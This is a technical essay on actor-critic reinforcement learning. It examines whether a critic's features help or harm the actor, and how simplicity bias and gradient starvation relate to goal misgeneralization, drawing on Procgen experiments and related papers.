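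$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar{v} - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar{v})^2$$

The second term penalizes variation within the response. For a correct response, outputs of 0.5 early and 0.9 later give a loss of 0.13, while a flat 0.7 gives 0.09. Over enough responses, the true values still have the lowest average loss, because the critic must predict before the outcome is known. But training data are limited, and neighboring states differ by only one token, so their updates change the critic in nearly the same way. During training, the critic became better at distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones, while its values varied less within each response.

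Applying the loss at only three well-separated points in each response reduced the critic's error by 11% to 36%, depending on the position in the response, and also improved the policy. So the flat values are at least partly due to how PPO trains its critic, rather than inherent in predicting returns.

### How the actor learns to rank anyway

A PPO actor can learn to rank actions well even when its critic has no good ranking of them. With λ = 1, the critic's forecast is only a baseline, so all information about which action is better comes from the outcome *R*. Kazemnejad and colleagues used this setting for PPO, and their models still learned. But a good ranking of steps speeds up learning. Their own method, which compares the values before and after each step, matched PPO's peak accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates on the larger model and 9 times fewer on a smaller one.

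Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic at all. It samples several responses to the same prompt and gives every token in response *i* the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where *r*ᵢ is the response's reward, and *r̄* and σᵣ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses are correct, each token in those two gets +1.73 and each token in the other six gets −0.58. After DeepSeek used GRPO to train its R1 reasoning model, most open-source developers dropped critics, according to Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*.

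Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally led when each update used few samples. GRPO caught up as batches grew, but it needed larger batches for longer tasks. On computer-terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 percentage points with batches of 128 or 512 attempts, and the methods tied at 2,048. In simulated control tasks, a critic used only as a baseline (λ = 1) did almost exactly as well as one whose predictions at later steps also contributed slightly to the advantages. In these control tasks, the critic helped mainly by reducing noise, which doesn't require it to rank actions.

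Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *EVPO* that, under simplifying assumptions, a critic reduces noise compared with a plain average exactly when it explains a positive share of the variance in returns. In their experiments, PPO beat GRPO by 61.1% to 23.4% on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a slippery grid, and by 31.4% to 15.6% on the puzzle game Sokoban. On math problems, GRPO was slightly ahead, 37.9% to 37.3%.

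### A corrected claim

Premise 3 needs to specify the kind of critic. A critic with an exact *Q* has all the information the actor needs, including the exact differences in *Q* between actions that an entropy bonus requires, so the actor needs no features beyond those required for an exact *Q*.

Predicting *V* and ranking actions require overlapping information, but each also requires some that the other doesn't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the actor's and critic's objectives as related but not identical. A critic of *V* has to separate states with different expected returns, while the actor has to separate states with different best actions. The critic needs more information when the same action is best at many different distances from the reward. The actor needs more when equally valuable states call for different actions, and a large entropy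 bonus or a long list of actions adds to what it needs. Since PPO's critic learns *V*, premise 3 can be true of a PPO agent in one task and false in another.

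## Does sharing a network give the actor the critic's features?

The examples so far treated the actor and the critic as separate functions, each free to rely on different features. But in many agents that learn from images, the two share most of their network. One stack of layers, φ, turns the observation *o* into a list of numbers *z*, the features. Two small output layers, called heads, read the same list:

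$$z = \varphi(o), \qquad h(o,a) = w_a \cdot z + b_a, \qquad \hat{V}(o) = v \cdot z + c$$

The actor's loss and the critic's loss therefore both shape φ.

The argument assumes that the actor learns whatever easily learned feature is enough to rank the actions, which may not hold when it shares a network with the critic. If the critic's loss has already trained the network to compute features that predict the return, the actor can use them without having to learn its own. For example, an actor that could have ranked the actions using a painted arrow may instead use the distance to the coin, because the network already computes it. The critic's stricter criterion would then narrow the actor's choice of features as well as the critic's.

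### What the actor's head does with the critic's features

An actor that shares a network with its critic can still ignore a feature, because its head can put zero weight on it. Suppose φ gives the corridor's actor a constant and the distance *d* that the critic needs. The score for right then exceeds the score for left by *u*₀ + *u*₁*d*. The actor goes right everywhere if *u*₀ is positive and *u*₁ is zero, so it doesn't need to use *d*.

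Gradient training is unlikely to leave the distance weight at zero, though. Suppose both weights start at zero, the five cells count equally, and the advantages come from the optimal *Q*. The first update then changes each weight in proportion to the action gap times the feature, summed over the cells. That sum is 7.19 for the constant and 18.76 for the distance, so the lead for right becomes proportional to 7.19 + 18.76*d*, which depends on the distance even though the actor could do without it.

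Now take the earlier test, with the coin in cell 2, the wall still in cell 7 and the agent in cell 3. The actor's move depends on what *d* was really measuring:

| What *d* measures | *d* now | Lead for right | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the coin, negative if the coin is on the left | −1 | −11.57 | Left |
| Distance to the coin, ignoring direction | 1 | 25.95 | Right |
| Distance to the wall, minus one | 3 | 63.46 | Right |

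In the first row, sharing helps. With only the constant, the actor would have gone right, but the critic's feature sends it to the coin. In the other two rows, the actor relies on a feature the critic needed and still goes the wrong way. All three versions of *d* are equal in every training cell, so the critic's loss is the same whichever one it learns, and sharing gives the actor that version even if it is a proxy.

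Actors seem to depend heavily on the critic's features when the input is an image. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) compared shared and separate networks for PPO on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games with procedurally generated levels. It concluded that sharing was critical there, though often unnecessary when the input has few dimensions. Agents with separate networks made no visible progress on many of the games. One explanation is that the actor's gradients are sparse and noisy, while the value loss gives a denser, steadier signal for learning to recognize what is on the screen.

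*Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that sharing can also cause problems. If the critic's loss dominates, the shared features may predict values well but be poor for improving the policy. If the actor's loss dominates, the critic may become inaccurate and destabilize training.

### Two levels of Ninja

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to argue that the extra information a critic requires can harm an actor that shares its features. They began with two levels of Ninja, a Procgen game that gives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. The opening screens show the agent, the bombs and a platform in equivalent positions, and the best action in both is to move right. But a PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. With γ = 0.999, the first screen has a value of 10 × 0.999²⁴ = 9.76 in the short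 level and 10 × 0.999⁵⁰ = 9.51 in the long one.

As in the corridor, the critic needs a distance that the actor can ignore. But the opening scene in Ninja doesn't show the end of the level or anything else that determines how far away it is, so the critic can tell the two values apart only by recognizing the level. The short level has a black background and the long one a blue background, so a critic could learn to predict a higher return when the background is black, even though the color wouldn't help it predict returns in a new level.

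In Ninja, the stricter target leads the critic to learn a proxy that the actor doesn't need. The shallow critic in the circuit task had a similar problem because its network was too weak to compute the true value. In Ninja, no network could compute the true value for a new level, because the observation doesn't contain the necessary information.

In this example, the critic seems to have little incentive to learn the background, because a critic that outputs 9.64 for both screens is off by only about 0.13. The incentive can be larger when the agent fails some levels, because a critic that recognizes the levels where the agent usually fails can avoid much larger errors. PPO, for example, had an average score of 7.3 on the Ninja training levels, so it reached the goal in roughly 73% of its attempts and failed the rest.

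In one test for memorization, Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents with shared networks on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels. In most games, agents trained on more levels scored higher on new levels but ended training with a higher value loss. So the agents with the least accurate critics generalized best, which is the opposite of what one would usually expect within a single environment.

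The number of levels could explain this correlation even if accurate values don't harm the actor, since more levels give the critic more to memorize and the actor more variety to learn from. A comparison at a fixed number of levels would be more informative.

The evidence that the critics memorized levels is stronger. Along one Ninja level, an agent trained on 200 levels predicted values that rose almost linearly with the step number, as they would if the critic had memorized how many steps remained. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend. In three games where the opening screen doesn't reveal the level's length, the predicted values of 200 opening screens also became more alike as the number of training levels grew.

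### Keeping the value loss away from the actor

If the value loss brings harmful features with it, the remedy is to train the actor's layers on something else. Raileanu and Fergus proposed decoupled advantage actor-critic (DAAC), which has two separate networks. One is an ordinary critic. The other contains the actor and an extra head that predicts the advantage of the action taken, so its full objective is

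$$L^{\text{DAAC}} = L^{\text{actor}} + c_1 H - c_2\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[(\hat{A}_t - g_t)^2\right]$$

Here *L*^actor is PPO's objective for the actor, *H* is the entropy bonus, *g*ₜ is the extra head's prediction, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are weights. The advantage head gives the actor's layers a dense training signal without training them to predict the level of the return. In the two Ninja levels, doing nothing on the first screen has about the same true advantage, although the values differ.

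A second version, IDAAC (the added *I* stands for "invariant"), also tries to remove information about time from the actor's features. A small network, the discriminator, receives the features of two observations from the same episode and outputs the probability *D* that the first came earlier. The actor's layers receive a penalty of

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log D - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-D)$$

which is smallest at *D* = ½, when the discriminator can only guess. Features that hide the order of the observations can't reveal how many steps remain.

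The main competing method was Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), by Cobbe and colleagues. It uses separate networks but periodically trains the actor's layers to predict returns, which is called value distillation. Each agent trained on 200 levels per game for 25 million steps. The first two columns below give Raileanu and Fergus's scores, averaged over all 16 games, as a percentage of PPO's. The last column comes from a rerun in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Moon, Lee and Song, 2022).

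| Method | Training levels | New levels | New levels, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 | 160.3 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 | 136.7 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 | not included |

In the original results, DAAC and IDAAC did better on new levels and PPG did better on the training levels, although the paper describes its own methods as ahead on both. That pattern fits the theory that predicting returns helps an actor memorize. In the rerun, however, PPG also did better on new levels, by more than 20 points. Moon and colleagues used the same settings for every game and say that the original DAAC results used different settings for each, but the original paper's appendix describes a single group of settings. Either way, DAAC's advantage over PPG on new levels isn't robust.

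Comparisons within Raileanu and Fergus's own code are easier to interpret. They compared DAAC with two variants on new levels. One kept the separate networks but had the extra head predict the value instead of the advantage, and the other added an advantage head to a shared network. DAAC was clearly better than both in most games and about equal in the rest. So in their setup, the value loss hurt the actor even when the agent had a separate critic, and adding the advantage loss didn't undo the harm.

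Another test by Raileanu and Fergus bears on whether the actor's head uses the critic's features. They took 1,000 observations from each of three games, including Ninja, and made ten copies of each observation with different backgrounds. Among agents trained on 200 levels, a new background changed the features of PPO and PPG agents more than those of DAAC and IDAAC agents. But the changes in the agents' action probabilities didn't differ significantly between methods. The actor's layers may therefore contain information about the background that has little effect on what the actor does. Raileanu and Fergus caution that differences in the probabilities can be misleading, because some actions have identical effects in these games.

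*Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) uses DAAC for an agent that picks the optimizer for each stage of a training run. The return depends strongly on how far the run has progressed and how much budget remains, while the agent has to compare the actions available at the current stage.

### What the two networks' features contain

Garcin and colleagues, whose assembly line illustrated how the two networks' needs can differ, also measured what trained networks had learned. Their tool was mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

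$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The mutual information is zero if the two quantities are independent. Writing *Z* for the features at one step and *Z*′ for those at the next, they estimated four quantities:

- *I*(*Z*;*L*), how well the features identify the training level *L*.
- *I*(*Z*;*V*), how well the features predict the return that followed.
- *I*((*Z*,*Z*′);*A*), how well the features before and after a step identify the action taken.
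- *I*(*Z*;*Z*′), how well the features distinguish consecutive observations from unrelated ones.

They trained PPO, PPG and a related method on all 16 Procgen games, with 200 levels and 25 million steps per game, once with shared layers and once with separate ones. At the end of training, they recorded about 65,000 steps of play and estimated the four quantities from 4,096 of them. They left out unfinished episodes, for which the return was unknown. For PPO, separating the networks changed the features as follows, relative to the shared network:

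| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Level identity | −20% | +35% |
| Return | +37% | +41% |
| Action taken | +23% | −48% |
| Next step's features | −96% | +324% |

Three of the rows match the theory's predictions. An ideal actor on the assembly line only has to represent "accept" or "reject", which carries no information about the next part. A critic's values are linked from step to step and depend on what lies ahead in a particular level, so the critic benefits from recognizing the level. The separate actor's features retained about 52% of the level information in the observations, compared with 65% for the shared network and 88% for the separate critic.

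Garcin and colleagues connect level information to performance with a theorem. If *D* is at least twice the largest possible return, and |*L*| is the number of training levels, then

$$\text{return on training levels} - \text{return on all levels} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A;L)}$$

where *Z*_A stands for the actor's features. With 200 levels, returns of at most 10 and features that identify every level perfectly, *I* is ln 200 = 5.3 and the bound is 4.6. Cutting the information by 20% lowers the bound by about 11%.

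In the second row of the table, the actor's features became 37% more informative about the return when the critic's loss no longer updated its layers. If the actor got its value information from that loss, its features should have become less informative.

Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations for the extra value information in the actor's features. Either the actor had become better at extracting it, perhaps because the advantages contain some of what the critic has learned, or the agent was now visiting states whose observations contained more of it. To test this, they divided the value information in the actor's features by the value information in the observations. The result was 89.3% with shared layers and 90.1% with separate ones, with standard errors of 2 and 4 percentage points. The actor was extracting about the same share of a larger total, which supports the second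 explanation, though a small improvement in extraction could have gone unnoticed.

They attribute the change in the data to the critic, which influences the actor's updates through the advantages and so affects where the agent goes. As evidence, they gave the critic an additional objective, MICo, which arranges the features so that distances between them reflect differences in value. In most cases, the observations the agent then collected contained more information about values, even though the objective did not apply to the actor. But separating the networks also improved the agents' scores, and a more successful agent may reach parts of the levels where the outcome is easier to see.

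This result matters for the feature-sharing objection because an actor can contain value information even when its network is separate from the critic's. It can pick up return-predicting features merely because they are visible in the states it visits.

Garcin and colleagues also tested DAAC's main idea, predicting the advantage, and found that it made no noticeable difference to performance. Without it, PPO with separate networks still beat PPO with shared ones on both training and new levels, and it also beat a shared network with four times as many parameters. This conflicts with Cobbe and colleagues' finding that separate networks fail on Procgen. The training schedule may explain the conflict. Garcin and colleagues' separate actor made one pass over each batch of data and the critic made nine, while their shared network made three passes for both. DAAC uses the same one-and-nine schedule,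 so some of its benefit may come from the schedule rather than from predicting the advantage.

### An effect of the critic that doesn't need shared features

*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* studies how a critic that can't distinguish levels affects the actor through the advantages. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) use a one-step task with three actions. The rewards for these actions are 1, 0.9 and 0.8 in an easy level, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in a hard level. The first action is best in both levels, so the actor doesn't need to distinguish them.

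Suppose the levels are equally common and the actor chooses at random. The value is 0.9 in the easy level and 0.2 in the hard one. A critic that can't tell them apart outputs 0.55, which gives these advantages:

| Level and action | Reward | Critic outputs 0.55 | Critic knows the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, best action | 1 | +0.45 | +0.1 |
| Easy, worst action | 0.8 | +0.25 | −0.1 |
| Hard, best action | 0.4 | −0.15 | +0.2 |
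| Hard, worst action | 0 | −0.55 | −0.2 |

Averaged over the two levels, the best action gets +0.15 and the worst gets −0.15 with either critic. But the actor learns from individual samples. With the less informed critic, an update can make the worst action in the easy level more likely and the best action in the hard level less likely. Liu and colleagues proved that the actor eventually learns the best action with either critic, though its policy changes very differently along the way.

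Giving the critic, but not the actor, a number identifying the level raised the average normalized return on new levels across the 16 Procgen games by 21.2% with one design and 40.8% with another. The critic plays no part in choosing actions after training, so it doesn't need numbers for the new levels.

These results support Raileanu and Fergus's view that level identity improves the critic's predictions but isn't needed by the actor. Giving the critic the level number directly may also reduce how much it learns to extract the level from the background, which could benefit an actor that shares its layers.

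### Why predicting returns can still help the actor

If return prediction encourages an actor to memorize levels, PPG should generalize badly, yet it performs well. PPG alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, it trains the actor and the critic on separate networks, much as PPO does. After 32 such updates, an auxiliary phase makes six passes over all the data from those updates. During this phase, an extra head on the actor's network learns to predict returns, while a penalty discourages changes in the policy:

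$$L^{\text{joint}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left(V_{\theta_\pi}(s_t) - V_t^{\text{target}}\right)^2\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s_t),\ \pi(\cdot|s_t)\right)\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities have moved. The extra head serves only to train the layers beneath it, and the agent never uses the head's predictions.

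PPG needed much less experience than PPO to learn nearly every game. Cobbe and colleagues found that frequent auxiliary phases hurt performance. They also built a single-network version in which the value loss can't change the shared layers during the policy phase. It did almost as well as the two-network version, which means much of the benefit comes from controlling when the value loss changes the features.

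*PPG Reloaded* (2023) later showed that the success of distillation depended on the penalty on changing the policy and the diversity of the data. With those in place, frequent distillation phases worked just as well as rare ones.

Garcin and colleagues repeated the experiment on data diversity while tracking the actor's features. Their ordinary PPO batch has 16,384 steps, and PPG's auxiliary batch has 524,288, which is 32 times as many. Level information in the actor's features rose mainly because of the extra gradient updates. Value information and performance rose only when the auxiliary batches were large and varied.

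They explain this by splitting the value information into two parts:

$$I(Z;V) = I(Z;V|L) + \left[I(Z;L) - I(Z;L|V)\right]$$

The first term is information about the return that is useful within any given level. In Ninja, for example, a bomb directly in front of the agent lowers the expected return in every level. The bracketed part depends on recognizing the level, such as when a black background indicates a short level. In a small batch, a few accidental associations between backgrounds and returns can reduce the value loss considerably. A large and varied batch should favor features like the bomb, which predict the return in many levels and also help in choosing actions.

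Other results fit this account. Training the actor to predict how the game responds to actions helped PPG and its relative, which use large batches, but not PPO. Randomly altering the images, which also makes the data more varied, helped all three methods. Adding MICo to the actor generally reduced performance and usually increased the amount of information about the level in the actor's features. Garcin and colleagues suggest that what the actor's layers learn to predict matters less than whether they learn something that holds across levels.

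Moon and colleagues' method, Delayed-Critic Policy Gradient (DCPG), returns to a single shared network. It trains the actor in a policy phase while keeping the critic's outputs nearly fixed, and trains the critic on a large store of data in an auxiliary phase while keeping the policy nearly fixed. On new levels, DCPG reached 184.5% of PPO's score, compared with 160.3% for PPG. Also training the shared layers to recognize valid transitions between states raised DCPG's score to 202.2%.

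Moon and colleagues got the idea from comparing the directions in which two states would each change the critic's weights. When the directions agree, learning about one state also helps with the other. As they increased the number of training levels toward 200, the directions agreed less, which suggests that the critic was memorizing individual states. The directions agreed more in DCPG's critic than in PPG's.

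One variant of DCPG computes the advantages with a second, fast-learning critic and uses the delayed critic only to train the actor's features. This variant still beat PPG on new levels in the four games shown, so at least part of DCPG's benefit comes from better features rather than better advantages.

*DNA* (2022) also uses separate networks but trains the actor's network to reproduce the critic's outputs. It argues that value learning is less noisy than policy learning, so the critic may identify important features first. The critic can therefore be a useful source of features for the actor, even if predicting returns requires more features than ranking actions does.

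Separating the networks doesn't always matter much. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared both designs on 9-by-9 Go. At the first checkpoint, the agent with separate networks won 61% of its games and the agent with shared layers won 53%, but both ended at 89%. The separate networks also needed twice the computation. The critic learned *Q*, which contains everything needed to rank the moves, so the features useful to the actor and the critic may have differed less than they would if the critic had learned *V*.

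### New levels and new goals

The Procgen experiments measure how well an agent plays new levels of a familiar game. The argument about proxies concerns which goal the agent pursues when the proxy and the intended goal require different actions, and an ordinary new level may not create that conflict. In the Procgen game CoinRun, the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that ignores the coin and heads right can also do well on new levels. IDAAC scored 9.4 on new CoinRun levels and PPO scored 8.6, but this is no evidence that the IDAAC agent was more inclined to pursue the coin.

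Level information has the same limitation as a measure. It can detect a memorized background, which differs between levels, but not a rule like "go right", which is the same in every level. If an actor's features are constant, *I*(*Z*_A;*L*) is zero, and Garcin and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the actor will do no worse on new levels from the same distribution. The always-right actor in the corridor meets this condition but still walks away from the coin when somebody moves it. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because moving the coin changes the distribution of levels.

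Some methods that improve performance on new levels could make goal misgeneralization more likely. IDAAC penalizes features that reveal the order of observations in an episode. The distance to the coin reveals this order because it shrinks as the agent approaches, so the penalty discourages the actor from representing it. In the corridor, this would push the actor toward the constant rule. IDAAC gives the penalty a small weight, and nobody has measured whether the penalty has this effect.

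No published experiment appears to compare shared and separate networks on goal misgeneralization. The closest large study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), covers more than 100 sequences of training tasks. Its agents learned to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and later chose between objects that shared only some of the original object's features. But all the agents had the same design, a single image-processing network with one head for the actor and one for the critic.

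Sharing may not have made much difference to the agents' choices in these mazes. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1 and reaching the object gave a reward of 1, so the critic's predictions had to depend on the distance to the object. In mazes where the red cross was the only object, its color and its shape were equally good for locating it. The critic's loss therefore didn't favor representing one over the other, so sharing layers couldn't have helped the actor learn which of them defined the goal.

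The measurements needed for a direct comparison already exist. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their agents on both the true goal and the proxy goal, to check that agents with low scores on the true goal were competently pursuing the proxy rather than failing at everything. The same scores could be compared between agents with shared layers and agents with separate ones. If the objection is right, the scores should differ mainly in tasks like the corridor with the painted arrow, where the actor needs only the arrow but the critic needs the distance to the coin.

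## Does a bias toward simple features remove the asymmetry?

Neural networks' tendency to rely on the simplest feature that fits their training data, called simplicity bias, suggests an objection to the whole argument about proxies. If training reliably finds the simplest solution, the number of other solutions that would have worked hardly matters, and the simplest feature may be the same for the actor and the critic. In the corridor, for example, both networks could rely on the end wall if it is easier to detect than the coin.

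How much this objection matters depends on how strong the bias is and whether it works the same way in a network that ranks actions as in one that predicts returns.

### Networks that ignore a perfectly good feature

The best-known evidence comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, in which Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built artificial datasets with two classes and several features. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs. A linear feature needs one piece, because one class lies above zero and the other below. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces. Each feature predicted the class perfectly on its own.

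The networks used only the simplest feature. To show this, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which destroys its relation to the class. In one test, shuffling all 249 complex features did not change how well the network separated the classes, while shuffling the one simple feature reduced its performance to chance. Networks trained without the simple feature used the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the complex features were not too hard to learn.

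The bias persisted even when it lowered accuracy. In another dataset, the linear feature predicted the class only 95% of the time, while the 7-slab features predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the linear feature and scored about 95% on new data.

The same group also stacked handwritten digits on photographs, so that a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

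Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that they could predict which feature a network would favor by testing how well a simple linear readout could recover each feature from the network's upper layers before training. Color was easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. When they trained networks on images in which two of these features predicted the label equally well, the networks favored color over shape and shape over texture. In another experiment, with strings of bits, a network favored an easy feature that matched the label 80% of the time over a harder one that matched it 90% of the time.

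They also found that the internal representations of a network trained to report both the easy and the hard feature closely resembled those of a network trained on the easy one alone. So when an actor and critic share a network, an easy feature may still dominate the input to the actor's head, even if the critic's loss makes the network learn a hard one.

### Gradient starvation

Once a network classifies a training example confidently using one feature, that example contributes almost nothing to further updates, leaving little signal for learning a second feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation.

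*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) made the idea precise for very wide networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. The paper proves that this happens under certain conditions when two features differ in strength and the training examples link them. It also repeats another group's example of a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that learns to follow the arrows can find every best move in the book without learning chess.

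An actor's updates shrink in a similar way. With two actions, the gradient of the expected return with respect to the actor's lead for moving right is

$$\pi(1-\pi) \times \text{action gap}$$

where π is the probability of moving right. In cell 3 of the corridor, where the gap is 1.539, this is 0.385 when the actor chooses at random and 0.015 when it goes right 99% of the time. The signal has fallen to a twenty-fifth of its original size, whatever feature the actor used to get there. The critic's gradient is proportional to the error in its prediction, so it stays large until the prediction is right. If the actor learns "go right" before either network has learned the distance to the coin, the critic still has a reason to learn the distance and the actor has almost none.

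Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes the square of the network's outputs, which stops the network from becoming increasingly confident. They tested it on handwritten digits whose color matched the class in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test images, and adding the penalty raised this to 68.4%. The highest possible score was 75% because the labels were deliberately noisy. They used test data to choose the strength of the penalty. The network still learned the color, but it also learned the shapes, which then outweighed the color.

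An entropy bonus might also reduce starvation, but at the common temperature of 0.01 it would have little effect until the actor assigned almost all its probability to one action.

### What later work confirms and limits

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, pointed out that early demonstrations of the bias used partly artificial datasets because it is hard to say what counts as a feature in natural data. They rigorously defined the bias for networks with one hidden layer and showed that these networks have it.

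*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a stronger result for a case like Hermann and Lampinen's. The true label depends on whether two bits differ, and a simple linear feature correlates with it. The two features interact during training, and the linear one eventually suppresses the one that determines the label. When the correlation is as strong as possible, the linear feature always dominates.

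*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examined the dataset of digits and photographs, treating the top-ranked components of a network's spectrum as its most important features. With this method, networks generally did use the photograph. The original finding therefore doesn't show that networks are unable to learn from the photograph whenever a digit is present.

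Which features a network uses also depends on more than their simplicity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a feature's predictivity, meaning how well it predicts the label, from its availability, meaning whatever makes a network more likely to use it than its predictivity alone would suggest. A proxy that is easy to learn is a highly available feature in this sense. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied the strength of simplicity bias in models trained to match images with text and found that different tasks benefit from different amounts of it.

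The amount of training data can change which feature wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the data as briefly as possible. The total length is

$$L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data given model})$$

A complex feature lengthens the description of the model but can shorten the description of the data. If it adds 1,000 bits to the model and saves 0.1 bits per example, it shortens the total description once there are more than 10,000 examples. Marty and colleagues predicted that networks would move from simple shortcuts to complex features as data accumulate, and their experiments on a partly artificial benchmark matched this prediction.

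On this account, a bias toward simple features affects the actor and critic differently. In the corridor, "go right" already predicts the best action in every cell, so knowing the distance to the coin doesn't improve the actor's predictions, however much data there is. The distance improves every prediction the critic makes, so with enough data the improvement outweighs the added complexity. However, more data still won't make the critic use the distance to the coin instead of the distance to the wall.

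### Two features, two losses

A small linear example shows when the loss matters. Suppose a label *y* is +1 or −1, and the input has two features, 3*y* and *y*. The first is easier to learn because it is larger. The model outputs a weighted sum of the features, and both weights start at zero.

Every example pushes the weights in the direction (3, 1), whether the loss is squared error or the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. With squared error, the weights stop at (0.3, 0.1), where the output is exactly *y*. The logistic loss keeps shrinking as the outputs grow, so the weights grow forever in the same 3-to-1 ratio. If the features later indicate different labels, as in the input (−3, 1), both models predict the label indicated by the first feature. When two features are fully redundant, as the coin and the wall are in the training corridors, predicting exact numbers does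 not protect against relying on the easier one.

Now let the first feature give only the sign of the target and the second its size. The target *t* is the lead in *Q* of moving right over moving left, and takes the values 1, 3, −1 and −3. The features are 3 times the sign of *t*, and *t* itself. A model that predicts *t* exactly has to satisfy

$$3w_1 + w_2 = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3w_1 + 3w_2 = 3$$

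The only solution is (0, 1), so it must ignore the easy feature and use the second.

An actor only needs to get the sign right. Each training input pushes its weights in the direction (3, 1) or (3, 3), so the first weight is always larger. Since the second feature is never larger than the first, the actor's output has the sign of the first feature whenever the two features have opposite signs. With the logistic loss, the weights again end up in the direction (3, 1).

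The two models don't differ at the start. If the actor learns from exact advantages, its first update points in the direction (6, 5), and so does the first update of the model that predicts *t*. They separate later, because the actor's updates fade while the prediction still has errors to correct. Most of the prediction error disappears quickly, and the rest shrinks about 20 times more slowly:

| Model | Weights | Output for (−3, 1) |
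|---|---|---|
| Ranking, logistic loss, after long training | Proportional to (3, 1) | Negative |
| Prediction, after the fast phase | (0.47, 0.34) | −1.08 |
| Prediction, fully trained | (0, 1) | +1 |

By the end of the fast phase, the squared error has fallen by 91%, from 5 to 0.44, but the model still follows the easy feature. A critic that stops training at this point would have the same proxy as the actor, even though further training on its loss would eventually eliminate that proxy.

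### Comparing the losses directly

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared inequalities and equations on the same labels. Their linear model received a feature that always gave the right answer, a shortcut ten times as large that was right for 90% of training examples, and 298 noise features. Trained on 1,000 examples with the logistic loss, the model classified all of them correctly. On data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, the model's accuracy fell below 40%.

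The model had used the shortcut for most of the examples and memorized the noise in the rest. The logistic loss favors the smallest weights that satisfy

$$y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1$$

for every example *i*, and using the large shortcut keeps the weights small. Puli and colleagues proved that the result changes if every example must satisfy an equation instead:

$$y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) = b$$

When the model must produce exact outputs and there are more examples than features, the only solution is to use only the perfect feature. The labels contain no information about size, so requiring exact outputs was enough to change which feature the model used.

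Their practical version uses losses, such as spectral decoupling, that discourage outputs from growing past a threshold. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Depending on the loss, this accuracy rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5% on the bird dataset, and from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8% for hair color in celebrity photographs.

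This supports the idea that a critic's loss protects better against shortcuts than an actor's, but the shortcut here was wrong for 10% of training examples. A shortcut that is always right also satisfies the equations, as in the example with features 3*y* and *y*. The proof also requires fewer features than examples, and large networks usually have far more weights than examples.

Squared error can favor shortcuts even when they are imperfect. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks on data that fall into clusters, where the largest clusters share the shortcut. If the cluster centers are at right angles to one another, the weight on the direction of cluster *k* has size

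$$|w_k| = \frac{p_k\, m_k}{\sigma^2 + p_k\, m_k^2}$$

where *p* is the cluster's share of the data, *m* is the distance of its center from zero and σ² is the average variance within clusters. Take a cluster with 45% of the data and another with 5%, both with *m* = 1. If σ² is 0.5, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, so the large cluster dominates. If σ² is 0.001, they are 0.998 and 0.980.

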